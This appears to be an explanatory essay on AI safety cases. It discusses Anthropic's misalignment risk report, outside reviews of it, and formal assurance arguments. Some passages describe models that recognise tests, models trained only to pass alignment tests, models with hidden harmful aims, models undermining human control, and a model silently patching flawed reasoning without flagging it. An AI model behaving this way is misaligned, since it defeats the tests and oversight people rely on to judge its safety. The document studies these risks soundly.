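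The claims make it easier to say exactly where one disagrees. But words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" are imprecise, especially when an author combines them. For claim 3, Anthropic offers four lines of support: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause problems, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic says that two of these lines make severe misalignment "unlikely", two make it "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely".

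How strongly several lines of evidence support a conclusion together depends on how independent they are. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 per cent chance of severe misalignment, then sees three reassuring results, each of which a misaligned model would produce only a quarter as often as a well-behaved one. If the results are independent, the odds of misalignment fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 576, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. But if a misaligned model that produces one of the results always produces the other two, three results are no stronger evidence than one, and the probability is still about 2.7 per cent. The second figure is about 16 times the first, but "very unlikely" could describe either. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several lines of evidence at once.

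Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether the evidence in the report supported its claims, and they could read examples that the public version leaves out. Those examples gave them the impression that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not examine the data the report summarised or repeat the tests. When a proof checker accepts a file, by contrast, anyone with the file can run the check again.

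Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

This is consistent, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Marabou's verdicts were also right even where its certificates failed, but another solver could confirm them, whereas the reviewers could only replace the flawed argument with their own judgement. Their reason is also temporary. If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough damage, each more capable model needs a new assessment, and good results for the last model are weak evidence about the next.

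Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or removed any part of it. They report that the company removed nothing and that they changed only minor points of wording and method, and none of their conclusions. The publication of a critical review is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to suppress criticism, but outsiders can't know whether a company with a veto has blocked other reviews.

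METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, covers the danger that AI systems speed up AI research. METR had much better access for this review, including a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose whether anything had been removed and whether any findings depended significantly on it. The two reviews cover different dangers, so comparing them doesn't show how much difference the access made.

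An earlier review by METR (2026), published in May, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same danger. METR also published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Reviewers can thus help improve an argument as well as grade it. But an author who revises until reviewers are satisfied may improve the wording more than the evidence.

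The risk report also includes an assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may well find gaps in the reasoning, and an overseer can check those independently. Claude's approval is less useful, because a reader who takes it as evidence that Claude is well aligned has already assumed that it is.

### Putting part of a safety case into logic

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have written safety cases for decades, and some have tried to make the reasoning checkable by computer. They often use the broader term *assurance case*, which also covers claims about properties such as security. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, contrasts these cases with older standards, which essentially specify only the evidence a developer must produce. An assurance case must also explain why the evidence supports the claim, so there is an argument to check.

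In Assurance 2.0, a method that Rushby developed with the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield, authors build the argument from a few standard kinds of step. Wherever possible, the claims below a step should guarantee the claim above it, and the author adds a "side-claim" to explain why they do. Reviewers write their doubts into the case as "defeaters", which the author must either answer or openly accept as remaining risks. The Clarissa tools for Assurance 2.0 translate the claims and steps of a case into logical rules, so that a solver can search for gaps and contradictions.

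A small safety case for a car could look like this, with the evidence in brackets:

```
The car always stops before it hits an obstacle
├─ A. The network detects every obstacle by the time
│     it is 30 metres away                    (road tests)
├─ B. The car brakes fully as soon as the network
│     detects an obstacle                     (formal proof)
└─ C. The car stops within 25 metres once it
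      brakes fully                            (track tests)

Side-claim: obstacles do not move towards the car
```

Written as a rule, the step is "if A, B, C and the side-claim hold, the car always stops before it hits an obstacle". A logic checker can catch some faults in this case but not others:

| Fault | Would a logic checker catch it? |
|---|---|
| The author deletes B | Yes, the conclusion no longer follows |
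| Another part of the case says that the car needs 35 metres on wet roads | Yes, if both claims are in the logic, because C makes no exception for wet roads |
| The author supports A by saying that the car always stops in time | Yes, the argument is circular |
| The road tests for A included only people and cars, and not fallen trees | No |
| The track tests for C used new tyres | No |
| Obstacles do move towards the car | No |

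The method catches faults in how claims relate to each other but doesn't check whether they are true of the road. The side-claim is false on any road with oncoming traffic, but the method makes the author write it down, so a reviewer can object to it.

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* shows that a word can still have two meanings in an argument after the argument is translated into logic. In its example, the premises say that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. A program concludes that the Desert Bank, a financial institution, is next to a river. The logic is valid, but "bank" stands for two different things. "Obstacle" could cause the same error in the car's safety case if it means the kinds of obstacle in the tests in A, but anything on the road in the conclusion. Defining "obstacle" in the logic would help only if someone compared the definition with what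 the testers had done.

### Is the logic worth the trouble?

Graydon surveyed 20 papers that propose putting such arguments wholly or partly into formal terms. Six of them claimed or implied that checking by machine would justify more confidence in the conclusions, but none gave substantial evidence for this. Nor did any of the 20 give substantial evidence of a problem that formalisation would solve. One paper did cite a study in which Greenwell and colleagues had found many fallacies in three real safety arguments. Graydon went through these and found that none was strictly a fault of logical form. The third column below adds illustrations from AI:

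| Fallacy | Times found | How it could look for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the wrong reasons | 16 | Citing a chatbot's politeness as evidence that it keeps data private |
| Ambiguous language | 10 | Using "harm" in two senses |
| Leaving out key evidence | 5 | Not mentioning a failed test |
| Red herring | 5 | Describing at length how much the company spends on safety |
| Generalising too quickly | 4 | Testing in English and concluding that the model is safe in every language |
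| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | Inferring from a low average error rate that no answer is dangerous |
| Assuming that the whole is like its parts | 2 | Concluding that a team of agents is safe because each agent is safe alone |

A checker would prevent some of these errors only if the author wrote the right rules. An author can add a rule such as "if people have reviewed the code and it passes its tests, it will meet its deadlines", and the checker will apply it. Graydon therefore expects formalisation to move many errors into the premises instead of removing them.

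Formal notation may also reduce the number of people who can follow a safety case, since managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors all read them and many have not studied logic. If the notation causes these readers to miss more faults than the checker finds, the system ends up less safe. The capture-the-flag experiment gives this worry little support, since participants did no better with English text than with formulas.

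Supporters of formalisation draw a different lesson from the three safety arguments. Two people had reviewed each argument, and each reviewer missed some fallacies that the other found. Supporters argue that if human review is that unreliable, software that makes arguments more precise could help. Graydon replies that the reviewers disagreed about informal fallacies, which software can't detect. Nobody knew how often reviewers miss formal fallacies.

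Rushby made a more careful case in his earlier papers, as Graydon summarises them. Rushby argued that because experts have limited time, software should check the simple deductions in an argument and leave the experts to judge the rest. In his own work, theorem provers had found subtle flaws in proofs. Reviewers could also explore an argument by removing an assumption and seeing which conclusions fail. In the car's safety case, for example, removing the side-claim would make the main conclusion fail, which would show reviewers how much depends on obstacles staying still. Rushby agreed that the benefit was still a hypothesis and called for experiments, and Graydon credits him as the only one in the survey to say so plainly.

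Graydon also warns against having people review only the informal parts of an argument, because a premise may look harmless until they see how the argument uses it. For example, "This task takes 250 milliseconds" may be true if nothing interrupts the task, but worthless in an argument about a computer that interrupts tasks all the time.

Experiments could settle the dispute. Graydon proposes giving two groups of volunteers the same argument. One group would look for every kind of fallacy, and the other only for informal ones, as if software had already dealt with the rest. Researchers could then see how much time the software would save and how many formal fallacies people miss without it. Other tests would compare how well managers and engineers understand formal and informal versions. No such results are available for Assurance 2.0 or Clarissa, so the best argument for them is still modest.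 They make authors state their assumptions and answer objections, which authors could also do without formal logic.

Language models have made translating arguments into logic much easier since the survey, which weakens the objection about effort. Faulty premises remain a problem, and a model may repair a gap in the argument without flagging it, as LeanSide did with students' mistakes.

### Claims that people can only argue in prose

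Some of the most important claims about today's large models have no formal version, such as the claim that a model has no hidden harmful aims. Proving this would require defining such aims as a property of the model's weights or outputs, which nobody knows how to do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are also no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that others could cleanly confirm or refute. Anthropic's eight claims have structure, but there is no agreed standard for what evidence each would need.

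People also have to use prose to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Tests can show that it failed at certain tasks with certain instructions and tools, but not that it would fail with better ones, and nobody is close to being able to prove this for every possible instruction in networks of this size. Claims about future models are even harder to support, and Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

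The claim that a list of dangers is complete will probably stay in prose even if verification improves. Graydon points out that most safety arguments include the inference that, because the developers looked for hazards adequately and dealt with all those they found, they have dealt with all hazards. An accident from a hazard that nobody thought of would refute it. An author can make the inference logically valid by replacing the first premise with "the developers have found every hazard", but that premise is open to the same doubt. Anthropic's claim 7, that its analysis of threats is sufficient, is a premise of this kind.

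Formal proof can cover only part of a claim about safeguards. Researchers could in principle prove that a program never passes on a model's request to move money without a person's approval, since this is a property of ordinary software. The argument would still need a prose premise about how reliably that person reviews requests, because they may have hundreds to approve in a day and very little time for each.
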